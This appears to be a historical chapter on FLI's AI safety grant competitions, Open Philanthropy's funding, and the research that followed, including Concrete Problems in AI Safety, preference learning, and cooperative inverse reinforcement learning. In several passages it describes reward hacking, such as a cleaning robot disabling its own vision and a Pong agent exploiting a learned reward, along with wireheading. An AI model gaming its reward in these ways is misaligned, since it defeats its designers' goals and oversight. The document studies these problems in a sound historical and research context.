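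Bostrom's centre alone received nearly twice as much. FLI awarded it $1.5 million, the most its rules allowed and 22% of all the money, for a joint venture between FHI and CSER that FLI described as a centre for studying AI policy. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) said the centre would also do technical research, and that the grant would make FHI the world's largest institute working on the long-term prospect of machines smarter than people. FHI was advertising for machine learning researchers at the time, so some of the money may have paid for people with that training, though Bostrom's institute would still have chosen their problems.

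These sums were large for the field. MIRI and FHI each had a budget of about $1 million a year, and GiveWell put MIRI's 2014 revenue at $1,237,557. Spread evenly over three years, the 2015 grants come to about $2.2 million a year, roughly what the two institutes were spending together. The academic row alone comes to nearly $1.2 million a year, so the programme added about as much academic safety research as MIRI had been doing. MIRI's $250,000 grant, spread the same way, was only about 7% of its 2014 revenue each year.

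The smallest grants bought very little. Katja Grace received one of them, $49,310, for AI Impacts, the forecasting project she ran at MIRI. Grace (2015) reported in *New funding for AI Impacts* that this and $8,700 from FHI would pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website.

### Three of the projects

Fallenstein's project at MIRI, *Aligning Superintelligence With Human Interests*, continued the institute's existing work. Fallenstein compared this work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's. In 1903, long before anyone could build a multistage rocket, Tsiolkovsky described a simple model of one and derived the equation for its motion. MIRI would likewise write simplified models of a powerful AI and study how they behaved. Its aims included developing a better model of a corrigible agent, one that accepts correction, and describing an agent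 that is part of the world it reasons about, instead of observing it from outside.

Fallenstein also wanted to start work on "ontology identification". Suppose programmers give a system the goal of protecting trees, and the system then learns a model of the world made up only of molecules. Nothing in the model is labelled "tree", so the system has to work out which arrangements of molecules its goal refers to. If it gets this wrong, it could pursue the goal as it interprets it and still let the trees die.

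The rocket comparison is flawed because Tsiolkovsky already knew the laws of motion that a rocket would obey, while nobody in 2015 had equally reliable laws for advanced AI. A theorem about an idealised agent might not apply to the systems people eventually built. FLI gave $196,650 to a critic who argued along these lines, Bas Steunebrink of the Swiss laboratory IDSIA. He wrote in his summary that mathematical proofs about self-modifying machines needed such unrealistic assumptions that they were "not proving much at all". He proposed to have a system make small, reversible changes to itself and keep only those that experience supported. But tests on a young system are reassuring only if it will behave the same way once it is more capable, and the risk theorists had warned that it might not.

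Dietterich, then president of AAAI, wanted to use his $200,000 grant to make AI systems behave carefully in situations nobody had anticipated. Early AI programs had complete information about the worlds they worked in, such as chess. Later ones used probabilities to handle uncertainty, but only for possibilities their designers had thought of.

Dietterich proposed to detect inputs unlike anything a system had learned from. Suppose a car's network has learned to sort objects into pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, and the car encounters a horse. The probabilities for the three classes must add up to one, so the network may well give "cyclist" a probability of 90%. A standard planner would then choose the action with the best expected result, assuming the object was probably a cyclist. Dietterich's planner would first rule out actions that might be unsafe, then pick the most useful of the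 rest, or it would request help from a person.

How well this works depends on how sensitive the detector is. If it wrongly flags one ordinary image in a hundred and the car takes ten images a second, it will raise a false alarm every ten seconds. A less sensitive detector will miss some horses. ML researchers could measure this trade-off on their existing systems without taking a view on superintelligence. Horvitz had asked a similar question in his plan for the Stanford study, so Dietterich's project is a good example of ML-grounded safety work that owed little to the risk theorists.

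Christiano got $50,000 for *Counterfactual Human Oversight*. He began with the risk theorists' worry that a capable system might pursue an incorrect or incomplete goal. Having a person approve every decision would reduce that danger but become slower and more expensive as systems improved. Christiano wanted the system to do what a human operator would have done if involved.

One way to do this would be to have the operator judge a random sample of decisions and train the system to predict how the operator would judge the rest. Say the system makes 1,000 decisions a day and the operator checks ten. Common mistakes will show up quickly, but a disastrous mistake that occurs once in 10,000 decisions will happen about every ten days and appear in the sample only about every 1,000 days. Christiano recognised that wrong predictions could cause harm. He also planned to study how people could supervise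 decisions too complicated for them to understand unaided.

Christiano's project is harder to assign to one reading than the other two projects. The risk theorists had raised the problem, but he turned it into a question about prediction and training data that ML researchers could work on. His project received a fifth as much money as Fallenstein's.

### Open Philanthropy's grant and Amodei's votes

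FLI's second funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation that then shared staff with GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains why the foundation added $1,186,000. Its staff regarded the competition as the first to seek out mainstream academic work on AI safety, and feared that good applicants would lose interest in the subject if FLI rejected them. After the first round of review, they concluded that $6 million would not fund all the promising proposals.

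The conditions on Musk's donation made the shortage worse. FLI had to spend exactly $2 million of it in each of three years, but most applicants wanted roughly equal sums each year. If $300,000 of the first year's money had gone to one-year projects, only $1.7 million would have been left for three-year projects, which would have used the same amount in each of the next two years. That would have left a total of $600,000 unspent. Open Philanthropy's money had no such restriction. Howie Lempel, its programme officer, also helped rearrange the budgets of about ten projects.

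Dario Amodei, an ML researcher who later joined OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic, was one of the foundation's technical advisers. He helped Lempel assess the first-round applications and joined the review panel. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports that he argued for 11 proposals to advance to the second round, and 10 did. Lempel and his colleagues believed, but were not certain, that none of the 10 would have advanced without him. Four received grants, the panel rejected four, and the other two either withdrew or failed.

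Amodei is the clearest example in the grant records of an ML researcher changing what got funded. If Open Philanthropy was right, he was responsible for about one grant in nine. He had this influence because an outside funder, not FLI, had asked for his advice.

Amodei's views may also have counted indirectly. GiveWell listed research areas that he and the foundation's other technical adviser, Jacob Steinhardt, had singled out, including learning human values, knowing when a prediction is unreliable, making decisions easier to understand, and coping with changes of context. Open Philanthropy included all four, along with forecasting, among the directions it found most promising. It gave funded projects as examples of each, including Dietterich's for changes of context. The funder seems to have adopted an agenda grounded in machine learning. This doesn't prove that Amodei and Steinhardt won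 those projects their grants, because the other reviewers may have liked them too.

Open Philanthropy was pleased with the results overall. It thought the panel had chosen on quality, without unduly favouring either mainstream academics or the existing safety groups. But it found some cutting-edge topics, including deep learning, "somewhat under-represented". Only one winning title, Li's *Understanding when a deep network is going to be wrong*, mentions deep networks. He received $121,642, under 2% of the total. Other projects may have used neural networks even though their titles don't mention them.

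Small budgets may be part of the explanation. FLI had originally suggested a minimum of $100,000, but on the advice of its expert reviewers it told finalists that proposals for less than that were more likely to succeed. Ten of the 32 project grants were for less than $100,000. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between the rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that a long application for a small sum had put them off, but never asked them. Deep learning researchers may have had particularly little reason to persist, since companies were competing to hire them. The priorities document cited no deep learning papers, which may also have made them feel that the competition was not for them.

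The foundation also complained about how FLI ran the competition. Some applicants did not understand which research was eligible, and a few were uneasy about who was on the review panel. FLI had overestimated the number of very strong first-round proposals when it asked Open Philanthropy how much it might give. The foundation concluded, among other lessons, that people from a field should comment on a competition's rules and letters before applicants see them. FLI had evidently not consulted AI researchers enough in this way. They judged the proposals and wrote many of them, but seem to have had much less influence on the competition's design.

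Open Philanthropy, the second donor, disclosed close personal ties to the people it was helping to fund. Nick Beckstead, who took part in its decisions, had worked at FHI and was still a research associate there. Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, had become an analyst at GiveWell. MIRI's current director shared a house with two other GiveWell analysts. Open Philanthropy was much closer to the risk theorists than an ordinary science funder would have been, though these ties don't show that anyone acted improperly.

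### The 2017 assessment

In April 2017 Open Philanthropy reviewed the programme after a year and a half. Much of the review rests on the opinions of Lempel and Daniel Dewey. Dewey had co-written the priorities document while at FHI and then helped FLI run the competition. He was now in charge of Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, so he was assessing a programme he had helped create. The foundation disclosed this, but an independent reviewer might have been harder on the grants.

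To avoid damaging reputations, the assessment mostly judges unnamed groups of projects.

| Projects | Open Philanthropy's judgement |
|---|---|
| 4 | Particularly likely to help the field grow |
| 9 others | Promising enough that it might have funded them itself, and unlikely to have happened without the competition |
| 6 on policy and strategy | Some probably would have happened anyway, and it would probably not have wanted to fund them |
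| 8 by people or groups in effective altruism | Somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway |
| 2 for rationality training | Likely to be valuable, and it later funded both organisations itself |

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worried about AI. The rationality grants went to the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, and to its summer programme. The table covers at most 29 of the 37 projects, and fewer if any project appears in two groups. Dewey had little confidence in his judgements, because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth. On these figures, he thought 13 of the 37 projects, about a third, were both good and likely either to have depended on the money or to help the field grow.

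Open Philanthropy also considered the projects its money had made possible, about eight of which had been below the cut-off when it decided to contribute. Going by their first-year reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Lempel thought the benefits had justified the money but was less sure that they had justified his time. He and Dewey took the success of Amodei's four proposals in the second round as a sign that Amodei had improved the panel, but this is a weak argument because Amodei was on the panel himself.

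FLI reported that grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. The paper count works out to a little over one per grant, which is respectable for small projects halfway through. But the workshop count includes events that grantees only attended, and we can't tell from either figure whether the research made anything safer or would have happened without the grants.

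The foundation singled out a workshop that Steinhardt held with support from the grant at the 2016 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. It thought the workshop had helped to build the field, though Steinhardt was an adviser to the foundation. The workshop is better evidence of influence on the field than the total of 87, because a workshop at ICML reaches machine learning researchers who would not have gone to a meeting on superintelligence.

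FLI may also have influenced government funding. Hector Munoz-Avila, an NSF programme director, contacted Russell, partly because of FLI's open letter. Russell then argued for wording similar to FLI's in an NSF call for research on systems that monitor and assess themselves. The NSF's budget was far larger than FLI's, so a few sentences in one of its calls could matter more than many small grants. The signatures on the letter helped Russell, a senior AI academic, influence what his own field would study, so it is hard to separate FLI's influence from his. Open Philanthropy was not sure whether the grant competition had played any part. It also suggested that the publicity might have contributed to DARPA's programme on explainable AI, but it had no evidence of this.

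The foundation, one of the funders, listed "increasing the perceived legitimacy and necessity of AI safety research" among the programme's probable benefits. It also thought that the effective altruist projects might gain slightly from appearing beside the others. It was therefore counting as a success exactly the effect that the legitimacy reading predicts. But it listed two further benefits that fit the agenda-setting reading: AI researchers in neighbouring fields had begun to consider what they might do about safety, and some had started lines of research that others could build on.

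By 2017 its main new worry was that some applicants had relabelled their existing work as AI safety instead of looking for unsolved problems in control or reliability. A laboratory that already studied outliers in medical scans, for example, could call that work "anomaly detection for safe AI" without changing it. If this was common, the academic row in the first table overstates how much new safety research FLI funded.

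Relabelling is hard to identify from outside, though. The same laboratory might have been working on a real safety problem all along without using the term. Whether its grant was wasted then depends on who decides what counts as safety research, which was itself in dispute. The grants were also small enough to encourage relabelling, since few professors would redirect a laboratory for so little money. Many projects received about $60,000 a year for three years, which Open Philanthropy thought was less than the cost of one graduate student.

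### The second round, in 2018

Open Philanthropy later gave FLI another $100,000, mainly to organise another call for technical proposals, though its *Future of Life Institute General Support* mentions "some reservations" about FLI's plans. FLI had said in 2015 that it would spend the remaining $4 million of Musk's pledge on the areas that proved most promising. For the second competition, announced in December 2017, it chose artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that can outperform people at all cognitive tasks, or learn to do so. Applicants now had to address AGI directly or explain why their work was a necessary step towards making it safe.

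FLI devoted the competition entirely to AGI because, although AI safety had grown a great deal since 2015, many of the new groups and funders were concentrating on problems with existing machine learning systems. FLI preferred to fund the work they were neglecting. Sceptics had been able to accept the cautious wording of the five longer-term Asilomar principles, but within a year FLI was citing those principles to justify the competition. It drew up the list of suggested topics with help from technical AI safety researchers and did not mention consulting the wider ML field.

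In the new call, FLI also warned that it was "very sensitive" to people "fishing for money" by relabelling an existing research programme. It said it would not fund such proposals, or renew any it had funded by mistake.

Competition was stiffer this time. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), 181 teams asked for $47 million, and ten of them, about one in eighteen, shared $2 million from Musk's original pledge. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists the winners.

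| Recipient | Project | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe, Yale | Governance of AI Programme | $276,000 |
| Marcus Hutter, Australian National University | The control problem for universal AI | $276,000 |
| Dorsa Sadigh, Stanford | Safe learning and verification of human-AI systems | $250,000 |
| Owain Evans, Oxford | Factored cognition | $225,000 |
| The Anh Han, Teesside | Incentives to comply with safety agreements in an AI race | $224,747 |
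| José Hernández-Orallo, Cambridge | Paradigms of AGI and their risks | $220,000 |
| Peter Stone, Texas | Teamwork and moral feedback for safe robots | $200,000 |
| Josh Tenenbaum, MIT | Reverse engineering fair cooperation | $150,000 |
| Stefano Ermon, Stanford | Value alignment and multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning | $100,000 |
| James Miller, Smith College | A guide to utility functions for AGI theorists | $78,289 |

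Of the winners, only Evans and Ermon had also won in 2015. MIRI received nothing, and no single award dominated the round as the award to Bostrom's centre had in 2015. Most of the winners were academics in computer science or related fields, and Sadigh, Stone and Ermon were working on robots or learning methods that ML researchers would have recognised.

The risk theorists' questions were nevertheless more prominent than in 2015. Hutter was studying the control problem, Bostrom's name for the problem of how to keep a superintelligent machine under human control. Han was studying the kind of race that the fifth Asilomar principle is meant to prevent. Evans was working on ways to split hard questions into parts that people can handle, which bears on Christiano's question of how to supervise decisions too complicated to judge unaided. None of the ten titles mentions deep learning, although by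 2018 it was the main method in AI. Deep learning researchers who wanted to work on the safety problems of existing ML systems had to find other funders, because FLI had deliberately left those problems to others.

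## Research and institutions that followed the conferences

Deep learning researchers found other backers for safety work, mainly the companies that employed them. In June 2016 six researchers, three of them at Google, published a list of safety problems in machine learning. Two months later Stuart Russell launched a research centre at Berkeley. In June 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published a method for training AI systems using people's judgements.

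*Making a Difference* (2015), an annual report by the Future of Life Institute, lists things other groups did "as a result of" the Puerto Rico conference, the open letters and the grants, including a workshop on AI and ethics at AAAI's conference in early 2015. Organisers of academic workshops usually call for papers months ahead, so preparations for this one had probably started before the Puerto Rico conference.

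Ranking the links between the conferences and later work by strength makes claims of influence easier to judge. The weakest link is presence, where someone behind the work attended a conference. Credit is stronger, where the researchers acknowledge the conference or its grants, in their papers or elsewhere. The strongest is dependence, where the work would probably not have happened without the conference.

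An attendee's involvement in later work is weak evidence that the conferences led to it. The records of the two conferences name 194 different people, and so few people worked on AI safety at the time that a serious paper on the subject with no attendee among its authors would have been surprising. Credit given to the conferences is better evidence, although researchers thank funders partly out of duty and rarely thank anyone for an informal conversation. To show that later work depended on the conferences, we would have to rule out other likely causes, such as Bostrom's book, Open Philanthropy's money and contacts, older friendships, and laboratories that were hiring anyway.

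### Five problems for a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is about accidents, defined as "unintended and harmful behavior" that results from poor design. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group. John Schulman was at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley. They wanted problems researchers could start experimenting on at once, and illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

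| Problem | How the robot goes wrong | Nearest topic in the 2015 priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean | Validity; also goals of limited scope, under control |
| Reward hacking | It earns reward for an office free of mess, so it disables its own vision | Validity: systems that manipulate their reward signal |
| Scalable oversight | It can't ask about every object, so it throws out somebody's phone | Control: saving human judgement for the decisions that matter most |
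| Safe exploration | While trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet | None |
| Distributional shift | It brings a factory's harsh cleaning materials into an office | Validity: how learned concepts carry over to new contexts |

Side effects and reward hacking arise when designers write down the wrong objective. Scalable oversight is a problem when designers can recognise good behaviour but can't practically check for it often. A robot with the right objective can still do harm because it has to learn by trying things, or because the data it learned from doesn't match the conditions where it now works.

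The obvious remedies often fail. A designer might try to prevent side effects by penalising the robot for any change to the room since it started, but the robot would then also try to stop people from moving the furniture. Amodei and colleagues considered comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but "nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is carrying a heavy box. They also considered penalising influence, using a standard measure of how precisely an agent's choices control what happens next. By that measure, a button that can cut the power to a million houses counts for one bit, the same as a light switch.

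Most of the list falls under validity, the 2015 heading for the question "Did I build the right system?" Verification is nearly absent because, as Amodei and colleagues noted, formal proof is often not feasible for modern machine learning. They left deliberate attacks to security researchers. They mention shutting a system down, the main long-term topic under the 2015 heading of control, only briefly when discussing side effects. Safe exploration is new, as the 2015 priorities have no passage on systems that do damage while they are still learning.

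The five problems have different origins. For safe exploration and distributional shift, Amodei and colleagues could review a sizable literature by ML researchers and statisticians. Some of them had also encountered distributional shift in their own work, when speech recognisers they had trained did badly on noisy recordings despite high confidence scores. They found much less earlier work on side effects and reward hacking, some of it by risk theorists. Stuart Armstrong of FHI had written about reducing an AI's impact in 2012, and MIRI had studied "wireheading", in which an agent takes control of its own reward. Scalable oversight has the same mixed origins as Christiano's 2015 grant project.

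"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" restated some of the risk theorists' problems without their scenarios and added others from machine learning practice. It said that superintelligence was unnecessary to the discussion and that bringing it in could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision".

Amodei and colleagues acknowledge that one of FLI's 2015 grants supported Christiano. They cite the open letter and the priorities document, but only among other calls for safety work. They credit informal essays by two co-authors, Christiano and Steinhardt, as inspiration, and both had attended the Puerto Rico conference. Seven of the 29 people they thank for comments and discussions had also attended, including Shane Legg, Ilya Sutskever and FLI's Viktoriya Krakovna.

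It seems unlikely that the paper depended on FLI's programme. The programme also supported a summer programme and a workshop of Steinhardt's, but the paper's acknowledgements mention only its support for Christiano. Google Brain encouraged the paper's publication. Open Philanthropy's network explains the paper at least as well. Amodei and Steinhardt were already advising the foundation in 2015, when they singled out several of the same problems, and the acknowledgements include three people who worked there by 2017. The two explanations overlap, because Amodei had sat on FLI's review panel on the foundation's behalf. Open Philanthropy later said that taking part in the competition might have deepened his engagement with AI safety, but it was not confident of this. If so, FLI's programme also contributed to the paper in a way that the acknowledgements don't mention.

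### Learning from human preferences

A year later Christiano and Amodei, both by then at OpenAI, worked with researchers at DeepMind on a practical method for one of the five problems, scalable oversight. Reinforcement learning needs a score for the system's behaviour. An Atari game supplies one, but nobody has a formula for how well a robot has scrambled an egg, and a robot that learns from a rough formula may maximise it without scrambling the egg well. A person could score the behaviour directly, but these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, too many for a person to score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore trained a second neural network to predict people's preferences and used it for most of the scoring.

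Their method has three parts, which all run at the same time:

1. The agent acts in its simulated world, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the agent's network to earn more of the reward that the second network predicts.
2. The program picks pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. A person says which clip is better, calls it a tie, or declines to compare them.
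3. The program adjusts the second network so that its predictions fit the person's choices so far.

The researchers predicted people's choices from the rewards with a formula much like the one behind chess ratings. If the network gives clip A a total reward of R₁ and clip B a total of R₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂). For totals of 3 and 2, the chance is 73%. If the person picks B, training lowers A's reward and raises B's. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time, so the predicted chance never exceeds 95%. To save effort, they trained several predictors and asked people mostly about clips on which the predictors disagreed, though in some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random.

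They tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and the seven Atari games DeepMind had used in 2013, hiding the real score from the agent. On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with access to the score. Atari was harder. With 5,500 comparisons from people, the agents learned a good deal in most games but never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because very short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human comparisons played better than the one trained on the real score, because the human judges rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

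The main result was that people had to judge less than 1% of what the agent did. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took under an hour, without anyone writing a formula for a backflip. For the Atari games, the researchers estimated the cost at about $25 of computing and $36 of labour at the American minimum wage.

They also produced a case of reward hacking. When they collected all the comparisons at the beginning, instead of throughout training, the agent in Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it kept up the same rally indefinitely. The second network had learned only part of what people wanted, and the agent maximised that part. This was a small example of the flawed goals that risk theorists describe, and one that people could observe and correct.

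Christiano and colleagues cited Bostrom's book, an article by Russell and *Concrete Problems* to explain why the problem mattered, but for their method they cited a long line of ML research on training agents from people's ratings and rankings. They said that their algorithm followed the basic approach of two papers by Riad Akrour and colleagues, from 2012 and 2014, and that their main contribution was to make it work with deep networks on much harder tasks.

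The only direct link between the paper and the conferences is that some of its authors attended. Christiano and Legg had been in Puerto Rico, and both appeared in the Asilomar programme with Amodei and Jan Leike five months before the paper came out. The collaboration may not have begun at Asilomar, since Leike had already co-written a 2016 paper with Owain Evans of FHI on a closely related problem, agents that incur a penalty when they observe their rewards. Christiano and colleagues thank OpenAI and DeepMind for supporting the collaboration, but do not thank FLI or the conferences.

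Christiano's 2015 grant is also an indirect link, since he had proposed to train a system to predict a human operator's judgement. FLI therefore paid for an early stage of the idea. By 2017, though, he worked at OpenAI and could probably have pursued it there without FLI's help. Older ties may explain the DeepMind half of the team. Legg and Leike had both been doctoral students of Marcus Hutter, and Legg had co-founded DeepMind, which took the catastrophe argument seriously years before FLI existed.

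### Russell's value learning and his Berkeley centre

Russell's central idea is older than the Puerto Rico conference. He told de Quetteville, in *Will AI rule the world?*, that it came to him on the Paris Metro while he was listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*. He thought that the purpose of AI should be to improve the quality of human experience, but that machines don't know what that is. De Quetteville places this "nearly 10 years" before an interview about Russell's 2019 book, while *AI and Uncertainty* dates it to a winter evening in 2014. The later date fits better, because Russell held a visiting chair in Paris from 2012 to 2014. Memories of inspiration can be unreliable, but his slides from Puerto Rico are firmer evidence. On the first morning, he was already presenting a cooperative version of inverse reinforcement learning in which the machine is unsure what people want.

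*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) expressed this mathematically. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works out someone's goals by watching them, has two flaws as a method for building a helpful robot. First, the robot adopts the person's goals as its own, so if it sees its owner wanting coffee, it starts wanting coffee itself when it should fetch some for the owner. Second, the method assumes that people act as efficiently as they can, which rules out teaching, since someone showing a robot how to make coffee might go slowly and point out where the spare beans are.

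The researchers therefore described a game played by a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on preferences that only the person knows. In one example, the person makes two items, which can be paperclips or staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49, and the robot knows only that the two values add up to one.

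If the person does what would be best without a robot, they make two paperclips. The robot concludes that paperclips matter more than staples, perhaps much more, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one paperclip and one staple, they lose 0.02 on their own work. But a robot that expects people to teach will infer that they care about both almost equally and will make 50 of each, worth 50 in total. The person therefore does better with an informative demonstration than with an efficient one.

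The best strategies are hard to compute. In the original approach, a program had to consider every possible rule for which action the person would take under each set of preferences they might have. With three actions and 20 possible sets of preferences, there are 3²⁰ such rules, or about 3.5 billion. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018), also co-written by Russell, avoided considering every rule by using the fact that the person already knows their own preferences. The new method could solve larger problems and no longer had to assume that the person was perfectly rational.

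Russell and his students drew more on AI research than on the risk theorists. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016) traces its method to Russell's own work of 1998 and 2000 and reuses the vacuum robot from his textbook. It opens with a 1960 quotation from the mathematician Norbert Wiener about making sure that we give machines the purpose we really desire. It cites Bostrom for the long-term importance of the problem. Russell had joined Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2014, so he was not isolated from the risk theorists when he developed these ideas.

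FLI is again credited with supporting the work, and here the evidence is unusually direct. The 2016 paper lists FLI among its funders. When the Center for Human-Compatible AI opened that August, *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) quoted Russell as saying that the work, "funded previously by FLI", was already leading to surprising new ideas. In the same statement he called it "the essential task of our age", a phrase he took from Bostrom.

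The centre itself depended on funding from Open Philanthropy. According to *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), the foundation gave $5,555,550 over five years, about sixteen times what Russell had received from FLI. It understood that he would not have announced such a centre without substantial new money, and it knew of no other funder likely to provide it soon. Russell's existing support came to about $2.1 million, of which FLI supplied roughly a sixth and Britain's Leverhulme Trust most of the rest.

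FLI may have helped to bring Russell and the foundation together. Howie Lempel, the foundation's main contact for FLI's grant competition, had been in Puerto Rico, and two of the centre's seven named collaborators, Bart Selman and Michael Wellman, held FLI grants. But the foundation would have had good reason to notice Russell anyway, because it had decided to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority for 2016 and said it knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic more focused on them.

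### The founding of OpenAI

If the Puerto Rico conference led to OpenAI, that would be its largest consequence, since OpenAI later created ChatGPT. OpenAI started as a non-profit in December 2015, eleven months after the conference. Two of its founders, Musk and Sutskever, had attended. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the two other leading figures, do not appear in the attendance records.

OpenAI's launch announcement describes the company's goal as advancing AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, without needing to make a financial return. It doesn't mention FLI or the conference. Musk invested $38 million in OpenAI in its first years (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026), nearly four times what he had promised FLI. He left in 2018 (Fox Business, *Federal jury delivers verdict on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*) and later sued, accusing Altman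 and Brockman of abandoning the founding mission for profit.

In May 2026, after a three-week trial, the jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jurors therefore did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charitable purpose (Michigan Public, 2026). The correspondence made public through the litigation is more useful than the verdict for understanding why OpenAI began. In an email of 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Musk has said that OpenAI exists because of his arguments with Google co-founder Larry Page, whom he thought too relaxed about safety.

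These are good alternative explanations, and they are hard to reconcile with any account in which OpenAI grew out of the consensus in San Juan. Google owned DeepMind, whose three founders had been on the conference's organising committee. Musk and Hassabis were both on the conference programme in January, and by the end of the year Musk was funding OpenAI, a competitor to DeepMind. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is another possible cause, since Musk had publicly recommended it in August 2014.

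The link is therefore that some of the founders attended the Puerto Rico conference. It may have had an influence that went unrecorded, for instance if Musk got to know Sutskever there, or if Sutskever came away more willing to leave Google for a laboratory with a public mission. Both are guesses. The founders' recorded reasons concern Google, and they would have had those reasons without the conference.

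### Which lines lasted

Learning from human preferences became a standard part of training AI systems. In 2022 OpenAI used it to make language models follow instructions, with people comparing written answers instead of video clips, and other developers adopted it for their chatbots. Long Ouyang, first author of OpenAI's 2022 paper, had won one of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants. The connection is loose, because the institute lists his project as one on helping people to write programs.

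*Concrete Problems* has lasted mainly as a source of vocabulary. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, described its list as a commonly cited taxonomy. They matched three of its problems with real uses of AI to look for difficulties that current frameworks do not adequately address. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) still cites the paper, along with the 2015 research priorities. These citations do not show that people use the paper's methods. Reward hacking, one of its five problems, is a daily concern for companies that train models by reinforcement learning. But penalties for side effects, which Amodei and colleagues discussed at length, do not seem to have become a routine part of training.

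Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) records a renewal of its grant to Russell's centre, worth nearly $12 million over five years, more than double the original sum. The leading companies do not train their models by solving Russell's two-player game, although Christiano and colleagues had pointed out that their method could count as a special case of it, in which the person may communicate only by stating preferences. The robot in Russell's version stays unsure what people want, which gives it a reason to let them switch it off. Developers usually train a network to predict people's preferences and then optimise a model against its predictions, so the model still learns from people but mostly without that lasting uncertainty.

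## What surveys of AI researchers show about opinion before and after

Only a small part of the machine learning field worked on safety in the years after Puerto Rico, so the growth of that work is poor evidence of what most researchers thought. Surveys of the wider field are better evidence. They can show whether and when concern rose, but not which of the two readings is correct, because concern should have risen under both.

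### What the guests at Puerto Rico guessed

In a text that the news site Pressenza republished, FLI wrote that most AI researchers at the Puerto Rico conference guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060, while some experts still thought it was centuries away. FLI gave neither the question nor the number of people who answered. It argued that since safety research might take decades, "it is prudent to start it now".

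Conference guests are a poor sample of AI researchers, however many of them answer. FLI invited the Puerto Rico guests to look for research directions that would increase the benefits of AI "while avoiding pitfalls" (Galef 2015, *AI Conference*), so someone who thought the subject silly had little reason to attend. Comparing guests' answers in 2015 and 2017 would also be misleading, because most of the Asilomar guests had not been in Puerto Rico, and the typical guess could have moved without anybody changing their mind.

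GiveWell (2015) had a similar objection to most earlier expert surveys, whose organisers had often chosen respondents by criteria such as attendance at a particular meeting. The choice of meeting can greatly affect the results. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 100 of 123 people said that machines would take more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it. Six years later, people at a pair of Oxford conferences on AGI gave even odds that machines would be able to do most jobs by 2040. The questions differed and AI had progressed, but the Dartmouth and Oxford conferences had also attracted very different people.

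### Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012–13

Both of those results appear in the best survey from before the conferences, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). Between November 2012 and May 2013, Müller and Bostrom contacted about 549 people in four groups, and 170 (31%) replied. They asked when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and what the long-run effect on humanity would be. For the second question, respondents divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

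| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for even odds | Mean chance of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
| AGI conferences in Oxford | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 8% |

Müller and Bostrom's headline finding was a 31% chance that the outcome of advanced AI would be bad or extremely bad. The AGI conferences, which Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, supplied 42% of the replies and raised that figure considerably. It was about 20% in the two groups that were not conference audiences. Toby Walsh similarly objected in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts, and that the AGI group typically expected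 advanced AI sooner than the others.

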